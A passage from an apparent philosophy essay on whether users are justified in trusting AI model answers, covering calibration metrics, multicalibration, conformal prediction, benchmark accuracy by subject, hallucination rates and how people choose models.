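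Dunn leaves open whether reliability is enough for justification, but Pettigrew (2018) argues in *What is justified credence?* that a credence is justified if it matches the objective probability of the proposition, given the ground on which the person bases it. He doesn't think calibration is valuable in itself, because it can be too easy to achieve. Someone who has a credence in the negation of every proposition she considers can be perfectly calibrated by giving 0.5 to everything. He values accuracy instead, and for any given ground, the credence with the highest expected accuracy equals the objective probability given that ground.

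For Nadia, the probability "given the ground" depends on what counts as her ground. It is 0.908 if her ground is that the model said so, and 0.40 if her ground is that the model said so about a rare drug interaction.

### Three measures of a confidence score

Suppose a model gives *N* answers at several levels of confidence. At level *j* it gives *n*ⱼ answers with confidence *b*ⱼ, and a share *r*ⱼ of them are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*:

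ECE = Σ (*n*ⱼ / *N*) × |*r*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ|

This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Dunn squares the gap, but both versions are zero when calibration is perfect.

The *Brier score* looks at answers one by one:

Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*b*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *b*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. Dunn explains that the Brier score is the sum of his squared calibration score and a *refinement score*, Σ (*n*ⱼ / *N*) × *r*ⱼ(1 − *r*ⱼ). The refinement score is low when the answers at each level are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong.

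*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Pick one correct answer and one wrong answer at random, and call their confidences *b*⁺ and *b*⁻. Then

AUROC = P(*b*⁺ > *b*⁻) + ½ P(*b*⁺ = *b*⁻),

which is the probability that the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

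The table applies all three to Nadia's thousand questions.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.908 for every answer | 0 | 0.0835 | 0.50 |
| 0.96 for common subjects, 0.80 for tax, 0.40 for drugs | 0 | 0.0667 | 0.77 |
| 1 for every correct answer, 0 for every wrong one | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three are perfectly calibrated. The first is useless for deciding which answers to check. It is 5.2 points too low on common subjects, 10.8 too high on tax and 50.8 too high on drugs, and it is calibrated only because these errors cancel out.

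The second is much more useful. If Nadia accepts only answers at 96%, her error rate falls from 9.2% to 4%, and she loses 140 of the 908 correct answers. She can't get below 4%, because 32 wrong answers about common subjects have the same 96% figure as 768 correct ones. The loss can be much larger. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

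The uniform figure is also correct only for a particular mix of questions. For the hospital pharmacist, half of whose questions are about drugs, 0.908 is 22.8 points too high on average, while the topic figures are still perfectly calibrated. Dunn counts cases that could easily have happened, so on his account the uniform figure is as reliable as the topic figures if the share of drug questions is a stable feature of running a care home, but not if Nadia could easily have asked more of them. This gives the topic-accuracy view a modest advantage, since its figures stay correct when the mix of questions changes.

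### The graining problem

Even if the mix is stable, most people would think a credence of 0.40 in the drug answer is better justified than one of 0.908. Calibration can't explain this, because both come from perfectly calibrated sets of confidences. Pettigrew calls this the *graining problem* in an earlier blog post with the same title. For example, someone draws a ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls, half white and half black, and sees that it is number 73 and white. One process uses only the number and gives a credence of 0.5 that the ball is white. Another also uses the color and gives a credence of almost 1. Both processes are calibrated, but someone who can see that the ball is white shouldn't be only 50% confident that it is.

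This is a new form of the generality problem. Reliabilists about outright belief had to decide how broadly to describe a process. Here they also have to decide how finely a process should sort its cases, and calibration doesn't settle that question.

Dunn discusses a similar case. Of 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 have a broken one. One process uses only the swelling and assigns every patient a 0.7 probability of a fracture. The other also uses pain. It assigns 0.9 to the 50 patients in severe pain, 45 of whom have a fracture, and 0.5 to the other 50, 25 of whom do. Any doctor would prefer the second. Dunn maintains that the two are equally reliable (provided these rates are no accident) and that the second has a further virtue, discrimination. He adds that a doctor who could use either would be better justified in using the second, because it uses all the evidence that the first does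 and more. This is sensible, but it means that evidence now explains part of the justification that reliability was meant to explain.

Pettigrew's solution relies on the person's *most inclusive ground*, which in the urn case includes the color as well as the number. In the later paper, he calls a credence *doxastically* justified if it matches the probability given the ground the person actually bases it on, and *propositionally* justified if it matches the probability given her most inclusive ground. So if Nadia is 90.8% confident just because the model said so, her credence is doxastically justified. It isn't propositionally justified, because she can see that the question is about drugs. The selection view and the topic-accuracy view would each be right about one kind of justification.

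The most inclusive ground also suggests that a topic's boundary lies wherever the user can notice a difference. But Nadia can also read the names of the two medicines. Those two are either safe together or not, so given their names the probability is 1 or 0, the same collapse that defeated Beebe's narrow types. Tang's *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* (2016) has a way to avoid this. According to Pettigrew, Tang takes the probability to be a frequency among propositions *like* this one. But then someone has to say which propositions are like it.

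In *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, Comesaña argues that the probability in such theories can only be *evidential*, a measure of how strongly the evidence supports the proposition. If he is right, the model's 40% accuracy on drugs matters only to the extent that Nadia's evidence reflects it, and this branch of reliabilism is close to the evidence view.

Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, returns to an idea Dunn rejected, scoring a credence by its average accuracy over relevantly similar situations. He applies this to the credences people have before they get any evidence, but it extends easily to Nadia. If accuracy is 1 minus the squared distance from the truth, a credence of 0.908 in each drug answer scores about 0.50, and a credence of 0.40 scores 0.76. Beddor conjectures that a justified credence needs the highest score the person can achieve on that topic. Nadia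 could have come close to 0.76 by having a pharmacist mark some test answers, so her credence of 0.908 isn't justified. A user with no way to check the answers might be justified in having the same credence. The threshold also handles Dunn's bird example. A credence of 0.7 in the cardinal meets it by scoring 0.79, the best available on that evidence, but a credence of 0.6 in the blue jay scores only 0.83 when a score of 0.95 was possible.

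### Calibration in many groups at once

A developer could require calibration in every group that matters, instead of choosing how finely to group cases. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced this requirement, called *multicalibration*, to make predictions about people fairer. In the paper's example, members of a disadvantaged community are less likely on average to repay loans, and a lender gives every member the same low score. The score can be perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole and still be unfair to the members who would repay.

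A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if every confidence level is accurate in every group, apart from a small fraction of cases. A confidence level *v* is accurate in a group *S* if, among the cases in *S* with confidence *v*, the share of positive outcomes (for Nadia, correct answers) is within a small tolerance *α* of *v*. The groups can overlap, so one answer might belong to "drug interactions", "yes-or-no questions" and "questions in Spanish".

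A developer can get there by repeated correction. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, describe a standard procedure. At each step it finds the group and confidence level with the largest value of

(share of all answers in that group at that level) × (confidence − accuracy)²

and resets the confidence there to the accuracy. The Brier score falls by exactly this amount. For someone starting with 0.908 everywhere, the values are 0.05 × 0.508² = 0.0129 for drugs, 0.0022 for common subjects and 0.0017 for tax. The procedure therefore corrects the drug answers first, and that step alone accounts for 77% of the improvement from 0.0835 to 0.0667. Fairness requirements often make predictions less accurate, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration costs next to nothing in accuracy.

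If every question is its own group, a multicalibrated predictor must give each answer its true probability of being correct, as Fedorova and colleagues point out. When a question has a settled answer and the model has already replied, this means knowing whether the reply is right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that nobody can learn this much from a small sample, so they set a minimum group size and consider only groups that someone could identify from the data in advance. An auditor can always find a set of cases afterwards that did better than predicted, such as the 20 drug answers that turned out to be right, but this counts against the predictor only if the set was identifiable beforehand.

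The algorithm is guaranteed to need no more than a certain number of marked examples, and this limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Halving the minimum group size multiplies the limit by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45.

Some definitions allow larger errors for small groups. Fedorova and colleagues' definition limits each group's average squared gap to *α* divided by the group's share of all cases. With *α* at 0.015, the limit for Nadia's drug questions is 0.015 / 0.05 = 0.3, and the actual squared gap is 0.508² = 0.258. So a developer could truthfully describe a uniform confidence of 0.908 as approximately multicalibrated by topic, even though it is 51 percentage points too high on drugs. A user who hears that a model's confidence is "calibrated by topic" should ask about the tolerance and the size of the smallest topic.

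The benefit of multicalibration also depends on which groups are used. Fedorova and colleagues calibrated confidence scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, topic by topic. On computer-security questions with scores between 70% and 80%, the model looked very well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But when the reasoning it wrote before answering covered several plausible answers, it was right 50.0% of the time, compared with 90.6% otherwise, at nearly the same confidence. Adding groups based on such features lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions, compared with using topics alone. Even groups based only on the reasoning substantially improved calibration across topics.

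This is a difficulty for the topic-accuracy view because it supports the idea, drawn earlier from Goldberg's work on testimony, that we should group a model's answers by how it produced them.

### What no method can promise

*Conformal prediction* offers a different guarantee. Instead of one answer with a confidence, it gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will *cover* the truth, meaning contain it. The guarantee requires only that the new case come from the same source as the cases used for calibration. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, distinguish two versions:

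- *marginal* coverage: P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*
- *conditional* coverage: P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*) given *X* = *x*) ≥ 1 − *α*, for almost every *x*

Here *X* is the case, *Y* is the truth about it, *C*(*X*) is the set, and *α* is the permitted failure rate. In one example, a doctor tells patients the range within which a drug will lower their blood pressure. With 95% marginal coverage, her statements are right for 95% of patients overall, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25. With conditional coverage, her statement to each patient would have a 95% chance of being right.

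Marginal coverage is easy to get. But earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman proved that conditional coverage is impossible without further assumptions, except with ranges so wide that they are useless. However many patients the doctor has seen, the next one might differ sharply from all of them, and nothing in the data can rule this out. (The proof doesn't apply to cases that recur exactly, so a developer can always check a question that thousands of people ask.)

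A weaker goal is coverage in every group above a certain size. A crude way to achieve it is to make failures very rare overall. If a method fails in at most 0.5% of all cases, it can't fail in more than 10% of any group that makes up at least 5% of them, because 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.10. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better if the guarantee has to apply to every such group.

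The same arithmetic gives the lowest accuracy a model could have on a topic, given its overall accuracy. Nadia's model makes 92 errors in 1,000 answers. If all of them were about common subjects, it would be right on 708 of those 800 questions, or 88.5%. If all of them were about tax, it would be right on 58 of 150, or 39%. This partly supports the selection view, because a good average does guarantee good accuracy on a topic that makes up most of what a person asks. But it guarantees nothing about a topic that makes up less than 9.2% of Nadia's questions, as drugs do.

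Coverage is possible, however, for groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25. Depending on how many features define similarity, it can also be possible for all groups of *similar* patients, which are much like the ranges of similar cases that Buijsman recommends. With few features and plenty of data, a method can guarantee coverage in every such group of reasonable size and still give narrow ranges. Barber and colleagues prove that with *n* past cases and 2*n* + 1 or more features, the crude method is again essentially the best, under a slightly stronger definition of coverage. For 500 test questions, that threshold is 1,001 features, and software that compares texts often uses more numbers than that to describe each text.

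Ye, Pan and Li (2026) apply these ideas to language models in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*. They sample many answers to a question and keep those that a separate checker scores above a cutoff. If the cutoff is the same for all questions, the kept answers include a correct one too rarely for hard questions, such as those about rare entities, and more often than necessary for easy ones. Their method adjusts the cutoff to chosen features of the question. On simulated data sorted into ten levels of difficulty, it stayed close to the target rate at every level. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast between questions about inventions and landmarks. A standard method and an adaptive one both reached the target on average, but only the adaptive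 one came close to it within each category.

### Coverage and justification

These theorems don't prove that nobody can be justified in believing a single answer, partly because a set of answers can cover the truth without giving anyone something to believe. For a yes-or-no question, the set "safe, unsafe" always covers the truth, so a conformal method could achieve perfect coverage on Nadia's drug questions by returning both answers every time. That wouldn't mislead her, and it would send her to the pharmacist, but it wouldn't justify a belief about the two medicines.

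Moreover, most theories of justification don't require a guarantee. The theorems concern what a method can guarantee *whatever the world is like*. Reliabilism requires only that a process be reliable in the world as it is, and a process can be reliable on drug questions even if nobody can prove it. The impossibility result therefore doesn't refute the topic-accuracy view.

The result bears more directly on the evidence view, because it shows what test results can't establish on their own. Statisticians can approach conditional coverage if they assume that similar cases have similar outcomes. People make such assumptions all the time, and are often justified. But Nadia's test results alone can't show that a question about two rare medicines resembles the ones she tested.

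### The price of checking a topic

The alternative is to test the topic directly. To estimate an accuracy *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, one needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

marked answers. For a margin of 5 percentage points, this comes to about 138 if the accuracy is near 90%, and about 369 if it is near 40%. Accuracies near one half are the hardest to pin down, so weak topics cost more to measure than strong ones. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

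Checking the model's confidence within a topic takes even more work, because each confidence level needs its own sample. With ten levels, from 5% to 95%, the same margin would require about 2,600 marked answers for one topic.

Nadia doesn't need this much precision to protect herself, since the five-question test suggested earlier would usually reveal a weakness on drugs as serious as her model's. But Pettigrew's account requires her credence to match the model's accuracy on the topic, which is much harder to achieve. If a pharmacist marked all 50 drug questions she asks in a year, she would have an estimate of 40% with a margin of almost 14 points either way. At that rate she would need more than seven years to collect 369 questions, and the developer would probably have replaced the model long before then.

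A certifier could collect marked answers much faster, but 200 topics at 369 questions each would take 73,800 of them, and the certifier would have to start again with every new version of the model. It could also test rare drug interactions only if it had included them in its list of topics.

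## How unevenly models err, and whether their confidence shows it

Nadia's table is hypothetical. If real models were about equally accurate on every subject, the selection view and the topic-accuracy view would rarely disagree. And if a model's confidence always dropped where its accuracy did, users could find its weak topics from its confidence figures alone. Recent tests provide evidence on both points, though few compare one model's accuracy across subjects.

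### Accuracy by subject

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis built from 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models must answer hard questions, such as which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case, from memory. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

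In November 2025, no model got more than 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions right. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right on a revised version without the questions that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. It declines to answer or is only partly right on the other 9%.

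Artificial Analysis also publishes a chart of the six domains, but it shades each domain from the best model's score to the worst's. Nadia can see from the shading which model leads in health, but not whether that model is better at health than at law, which she needs to know when deciding whether to believe an answer.

HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard academic questions, allows a comparison within one model, though between kinds of question rather than subjects. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both get 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. GPT-6 Astra's overall score of 64% thus combines two rates 28 points apart.

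*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) also found large differences between academic fields in how often models made up references. The rate was 26.6% in AI and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. The paper's explanation is that models make up fewer references in fields with more literature in their training data, and that much of structural engineering's literature is in subscription journals. Four fields are too few to establish this, but the results support Nadia's suspicion that models do worst on subjects few people write about.

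These gaps are all smaller than the 56-point gap between Nadia's common subjects and her drug questions. But they are between very broad categories, and an average for "biomedicine" could easily hide poor accuracy on a topic as narrow as rare drug interactions.

The figures also depend on how the testers chose their questions. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues cut an earlier set of 4,326 factual questions to 1,000. They discarded questions that all the leading models could answer, because those questions can't distinguish between the models. Ordinary users ask many easy questions, so a model's score on such a test will usually be lower than its accuracy in everyday use. Differences between subjects may also partly reflect how hard the testers made the questions in each.

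A model's overall accuracy also depends on which topics the questions cover. The earlier set, for example, included 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues balanced the topics but reported only overall scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 55.3%. Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 70.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic report.

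Most of this evidence comes from questions in English. Jackson and colleagues used only English questions, many from American and British sources, and warn against extending the results to other languages and cultures. A care home manager who asks about medicines in Welsh can't assume that a model's score in English applies to the answers she gets.

### Does the best model change with the subject?

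In November 2025, the best model depended on the domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest Omniscience Index overall and led in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science. Someone who chose the overall leader for health information would have missed Grok 4, which scored higher on health. Jackson and colleagues therefore advise people to choose a model by its performance in the domain they need.

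More recent results are mixed. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 an overall score of 58 across nine tests and GPT-6 Astra 57. GPT-6 Astra was 11 points ahead on research-level physics (72% to 61%), while Claude Opus 5.5 led by 4 points on a coding test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader overall but had the best score on a test of complex computer work. The tests differ in type of task as well as subject, so they are only indirect evidence about factual answers.

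The same pattern appears in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, who tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 domains. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they call it bad at software engineering.

Claude Fable 5 came first in all six of Artificial Analysis's industry indices in July 2026, according to The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, but the order of the models below the top few changed considerably from one industry to another. These differences matter more as the leading models become harder to tell apart on average, a trend that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes.

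When one model comes first in every category, as Fable 5 did, a user has good reason to choose it for everything, but the best available model for rare drug interactions could still be wrong about most of them.

### Models that decline to answer

A model could make its weak topics much less dangerous by declining to answer when it doesn't know. Zagzebski's defense of deference relied on authorities to suspend judgment when the evidence is inconclusive.

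Models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer when they don't have the right one. Artificial Analysis measures this with a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right. The figures above imply a rate of about 57% (12 out of 21) for Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that gets at least 45% of the questions right (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*).

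Which model is the better source depends on how bad it is to believe something false. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon gets exactly 45% right and so is wrong on 4.2% of the remaining 55%, or about 2.3% of all questions. If a false belief is *k* times as bad as a true one is good, a user who believes every answer scores 79 − 12*k* per hundred questions with Claude Fable 5.2 and 45 − 2.3*k* with Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 is better when *k* is below about 3.5, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better above that. (If Gemini 4 Carbon gets more than 45% right, this threshold is lower.) Someone settling a pub quiz argument should probably use Claude Fable 5.2, but someone asking about medicines may want the model that more often leaves a question unanswered.

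A model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it holds back when uncertain. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 led a general index when it came out, but trailed Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience and answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor did. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than its peers, but also gave more wrong ones and was less likely to say it didn't have the answer.

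### Confidence by subject

When a model does answer, its stated confidence might still warn users that it is weak in that subject. Cacioli (2026) tested this on 33 models in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*. The models answered up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam covering 57 subjects, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Cacioli sorted the subjects into six groups and, for each group, calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

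The AUROC, averaged over the models, was 0.750 for applied and professional subjects, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. The applied subjects also had the lowest accuracy, 82.8%, compared with 92.2% for the humanities. So the models' confidence was most informative on the subjects where they were least accurate.

The average can be misleading for a particular model, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.712 overall, but 0.889 in applied subjects and 0.485 in natural science, which is no better than chance. A user who had learned from applied questions to rely on the model's confidence could not have used it to tell right answers from wrong ones in natural science.

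Cacioli found that profiles like this aren't reliable. When he split the questions randomly in half and computed each model's profile from each half, the two profiles barely agreed (the typical correlation was about 0.16). The problem is worse for accurate models, because they make few errors to study. The median was 20 errors per model and subject group, and some groups had only two.

The groups are also questionable. If "natural science" were a real unit, a model whose confidence was informative in one science should tend to have informative confidence in the others. Cacioli found that subjects in the same group were no more alike in this respect than subjects in different groups. He left out college medicine because it could have fit under either natural science or applied subjects. This is the topic-accuracy view's boundary problem again, and here someone had to draw the boundary to get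 any results.

A developer could try to correct a model's confidence subject by subject, but that requires questions like the ones users will ask, with the model's answers marked right or wrong. Fedorova and colleagues call this the main limitation of such methods. A model's record on chemistry trivia, for instance, may be a poor guide to how safe its chemistry advice is for home projects. They think features of a model's written reasoning may carry over between settings better than topics do.

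Models seem to recognize some kinds of ignorance. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these, the models tended to state a confidence of 25%, which is correct for a pure guess. Other questions asked for a particular word in a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The worst-calibrated model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on those. A question about two rare medicines is more like the *Harry Potter* question, because it has a findable answer and its wording gives no sign that the model hasn't learned it.

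The study also reports that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak, because the two models have the same Brier score to three decimal places (0.103), and the Brier score measures more than calibration. It is more telling that five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

### Too confident on hard questions

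In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared the confidence and accuracy of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions of varying difficulty. They published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick flattering analyses afterwards. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic puzzles but underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

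Since those question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, Michael and colleagues devised *LifeEval*, which changes only the difficulty. A model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, and guesses the age at death. It also states how likely it is that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. (The plan had called for marking each guess simply right or wrong. The researchers switched to probabilities, which should make the results less noisy.)

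| Required closeness | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

From the hardest version to the easiest, the actual probability rises by 82 points but the confidence rises by only 46. People show the same *hard-easy effect*. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it stays too close to the middle.

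If Nadia's model followed a straight line through those two points, it would state a confidence of about 83% on common subjects, 74% on tax and 51% on drugs, while its real accuracy is 96%, 80% and 40%. All three figures would be wrong but in the right order, and she might well check with the pharmacist after seeing confidence drop to 51%.

Hard questions are probably easier to recognize in LifeEval than in real life. Guessing a lifespan to within a year is obviously harder than guessing it to within 20 years, but a model that hasn't learned about an interaction between two medicines may have no such sign that a question about it is hard.

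The averages also hide a large difference between *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and other models. On LifeEval, reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. The correlation between their confidence and the actual probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. The 2024 models that were most overconfident, such as Claude Haiku 3, are now outdated, so the table above may overstate the problem for current models.

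### Faithful uncertainty

Even with better calibration, Nadia couldn't tell which answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues reviewed earlier measurements of AUROC on realistic factual questions, and most fell between 0.70 and 0.85. With an AUROC of 0.71, their simulated model lost 52% of its correct answers when its error rate was cut from 25% to 5%. At 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of about 0.95, and they say no current method comes near that on questions that depend on knowledge.

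Several of those measurements come from old models such as GPT-4, but the newer models Cacioli tested did no better. The highest overall figure among his 33 models was 0.806, for Claude Opus 4.6.

Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. Cacioli gives examples of both kinds of improvement. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of the confident mistakes of an earlier model, Gemma 3 27B, but its average confidence on new mistakes was 91%. Claude Opus 4.5 showed some improvement in self-assessment. On confident mistakes that it shared with Claude Opus 4.1, its average confidence was 81%, compared with 89% for the older model, but few users would take 81% as a warning.

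Since withholding doubtful answers means losing many correct ones, Yona and colleagues propose that models express their doubts instead. Their goal is *faithful uncertainty*, which means that a model's stated confidence should match its internal confidence, or how consistently it would give the same answer if asked again. If a model would call Nadia's two medicines safe six times out of ten and unsafe the other four, it should tell her that they are probably safe but that it is far from sure. A model with 100 answers like this, 60 of them correct, would have to withhold those 60 to avoid the 40 errors. With faithful uncertainty, it can give all 100 as tentative suggestions.

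This proposal is attractive because a model can achieve it without access to the truth, just by matching its words to its own internal state. Current models often fail to do even this, and usually sound sure when they aren't. Putting uncertainty into words also seems to be a separate difficulty. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for expressing how likely an event was, but no model scored above 0.40 on the tasks about expressing uncertainty.

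Training a model to hedge well is also difficult. Developers can show it examples, but the right amount of hedging depends on what the model knows, which changes as it learns. The model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. Yona and colleagues would count that as a failure, because the hedge wouldn't reflect the model's internal state. But Nadia might be quite happy with it, since it would warn her about the topic on which her model is weak.

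Faithful uncertainty doesn't prevent what Yona and colleagues call *honest mistakes*, where a model is confident and wrong. The only remedy they offer is for models to learn more. If Nadia's model would call the medicines safe ten times out of ten, a faithful answer sounds certain whether or not they are safe. So a hedge gives Nadia a good reason to doubt an answer, but the lack of one supports the answer only to the extent that the model's consistent answers about drugs are usually right. She again needs evidence about the topic to know how often they are.

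### What search changes

Many models can now look things up, which can prevent many errors. Haas and colleagues found that models that scored 55% or less from memory on SimpleQA Verified were nearly perfect with tools. This benchmark is especially favorable to search because its question writers had to supply web pages containing the answers. A search can't find information about taking two medicines together if nobody has published any.

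How well a model searches also depends on what it has already learned. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model may need to understand an acronym before it can search for it properly. Yona and colleagues add that a model has to decide when to search and what to do when a page contradicts its training. A model that misjudges its own knowledge will sometimes skip a search it needed or accept a page's wrong claim over the correct one it learned.

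Letting a model search when it is unsure affects which errors are left. Suppose Nadia's model is unsure about 30 of her 50 drug questions and would get 5 of those right from memory. It is confident about the other 20 and gets 15 right. With a search tool that it uses whenever it is unsure, it gets 27 of the 30 right.

| | Correct | Wrong where unsure | Wrong where confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 20 | 25 | 5 |
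| With search when unsure | 42 | 3 | 5 |

Accuracy on drugs rises from 40% to 84%, which would satisfy many versions of the topic-accuracy view. But confident mistakes rise from a sixth of the errors to five-eighths, because search has mostly removed errors that a faithful model would have warned Nadia about. To catch the five confident mistakes, she would need the model to search even when it is confident, or she would have to check its confident answers herself.

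## How people choose a model, and how well the choice predicts accuracy

The selection view assumes that people's ways of choosing a model usually lead them to a good one. The 95% success rate for Nadia's comparison was invented, but a comparison like hers could be that reliable. Suppose she draws 20 questions at random from those she will go on to ask and gives them to two models, one that is right 90.8% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time. If the models make their mistakes independently and she tosses a coin when they tie, she will pick the better one about 96% of the time.

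Models with similar accuracy are much harder to tell apart. If the other model were right 88% of the time, she would need about 650 questions to have a 95% chance of picking the better one, though the wrong choice would lower her accuracy by less than three percentage points. A random set of 20 questions has a 36% chance of including no drug questions. So a short test can be a good way to avoid a poor model but may give her no information about rare drug interactions.

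But do people test models before relying on them?

### How users explain their choices

In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten people in their twenties keep a diary of their AI use for four days and then interviewed them. All ten already used at least two AI services regularly, and six were graduate students. They made 129 entries, each recording which model they used and why.

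Some participants settled on a model because of an early impression. One found ChatGPT showy and Claude "calm, concise, and clear", and has trusted Claude for writing ever since. Others followed recommendations from people around them or experts' posts on LinkedIn. Cost mattered to two participants. One of them, a computer science student who was spending over $10 a day, ignored other people's opinions and relied on benchmarks. He said he switches immediately when a new model scores higher.

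A wildlife photographer came closest to Nadia's method. He preferred Gemini because it identified birds as a birdwatcher would, starting with features such as beak shape. He knows birds well enough to judge its answers, so his impression is decent evidence of how well Gemini identifies them. It is much weaker evidence of how well Gemini does anything else, yet he was one of four participants who relied on a single favorite model for both work and private life.

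Of the other six, three used their main model only for work, and three had one main model for work and another for private use. All ten also used secondary models. Five used different models for different stages of a job, for example brainstorming with ChatGPT and then polishing the text with Claude. Four checked important answers with a second model. Using several models in these ways is more discriminating than choosing one for everything, but it depends on knowing what each model is good at, and one developer said he chose by the "specific feeling" he remembered from past use.

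Three participants sometimes blamed a bad answer on their own wording and tried again with the same model. They may often have been right, but someone who always explains failures this way will never discover that a model is weak on a subject.

### Brand, defaults and price

A sample of ten people recruited because they use several models can't show how common any of this is. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task. The clearest specialization was in coding, where Claude's share rose to 33%, compared with ChatGPT's 39%.

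Reputation seems to strongly influence which assistants people trust. Of the people who had heard of ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. The equivalent figures were 60% for Gemini and 41% for Claude. Among Claude's users, 76% ranked it in their top three. Zou concludes that Claude has to earn trust through use, but acknowledges that the survey can't establish whether using an assistant raises trust or people choose assistants they already trust. Zou is mainly interested in whether people trust a company to handle their information responsibly, which is different from trusting its answers.

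In a YouGov survey of American users, 33.7% preferred ChatGPT in July 2026 and 18.2% preferred Gemini (EMARKETER, *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*, 2026). Users also considered these two the most accurate, followed by Claude. But Claude Fable 5 led all of Artificial Analysis's industry indices that month, so public opinion about accuracy matched popularity more closely than it matched those test results. However, Fable 5 was expensive, and by Zou's figures about two thirds of ChatGPT's and Claude's users don't pay, so many respondents were probably judging a different model.

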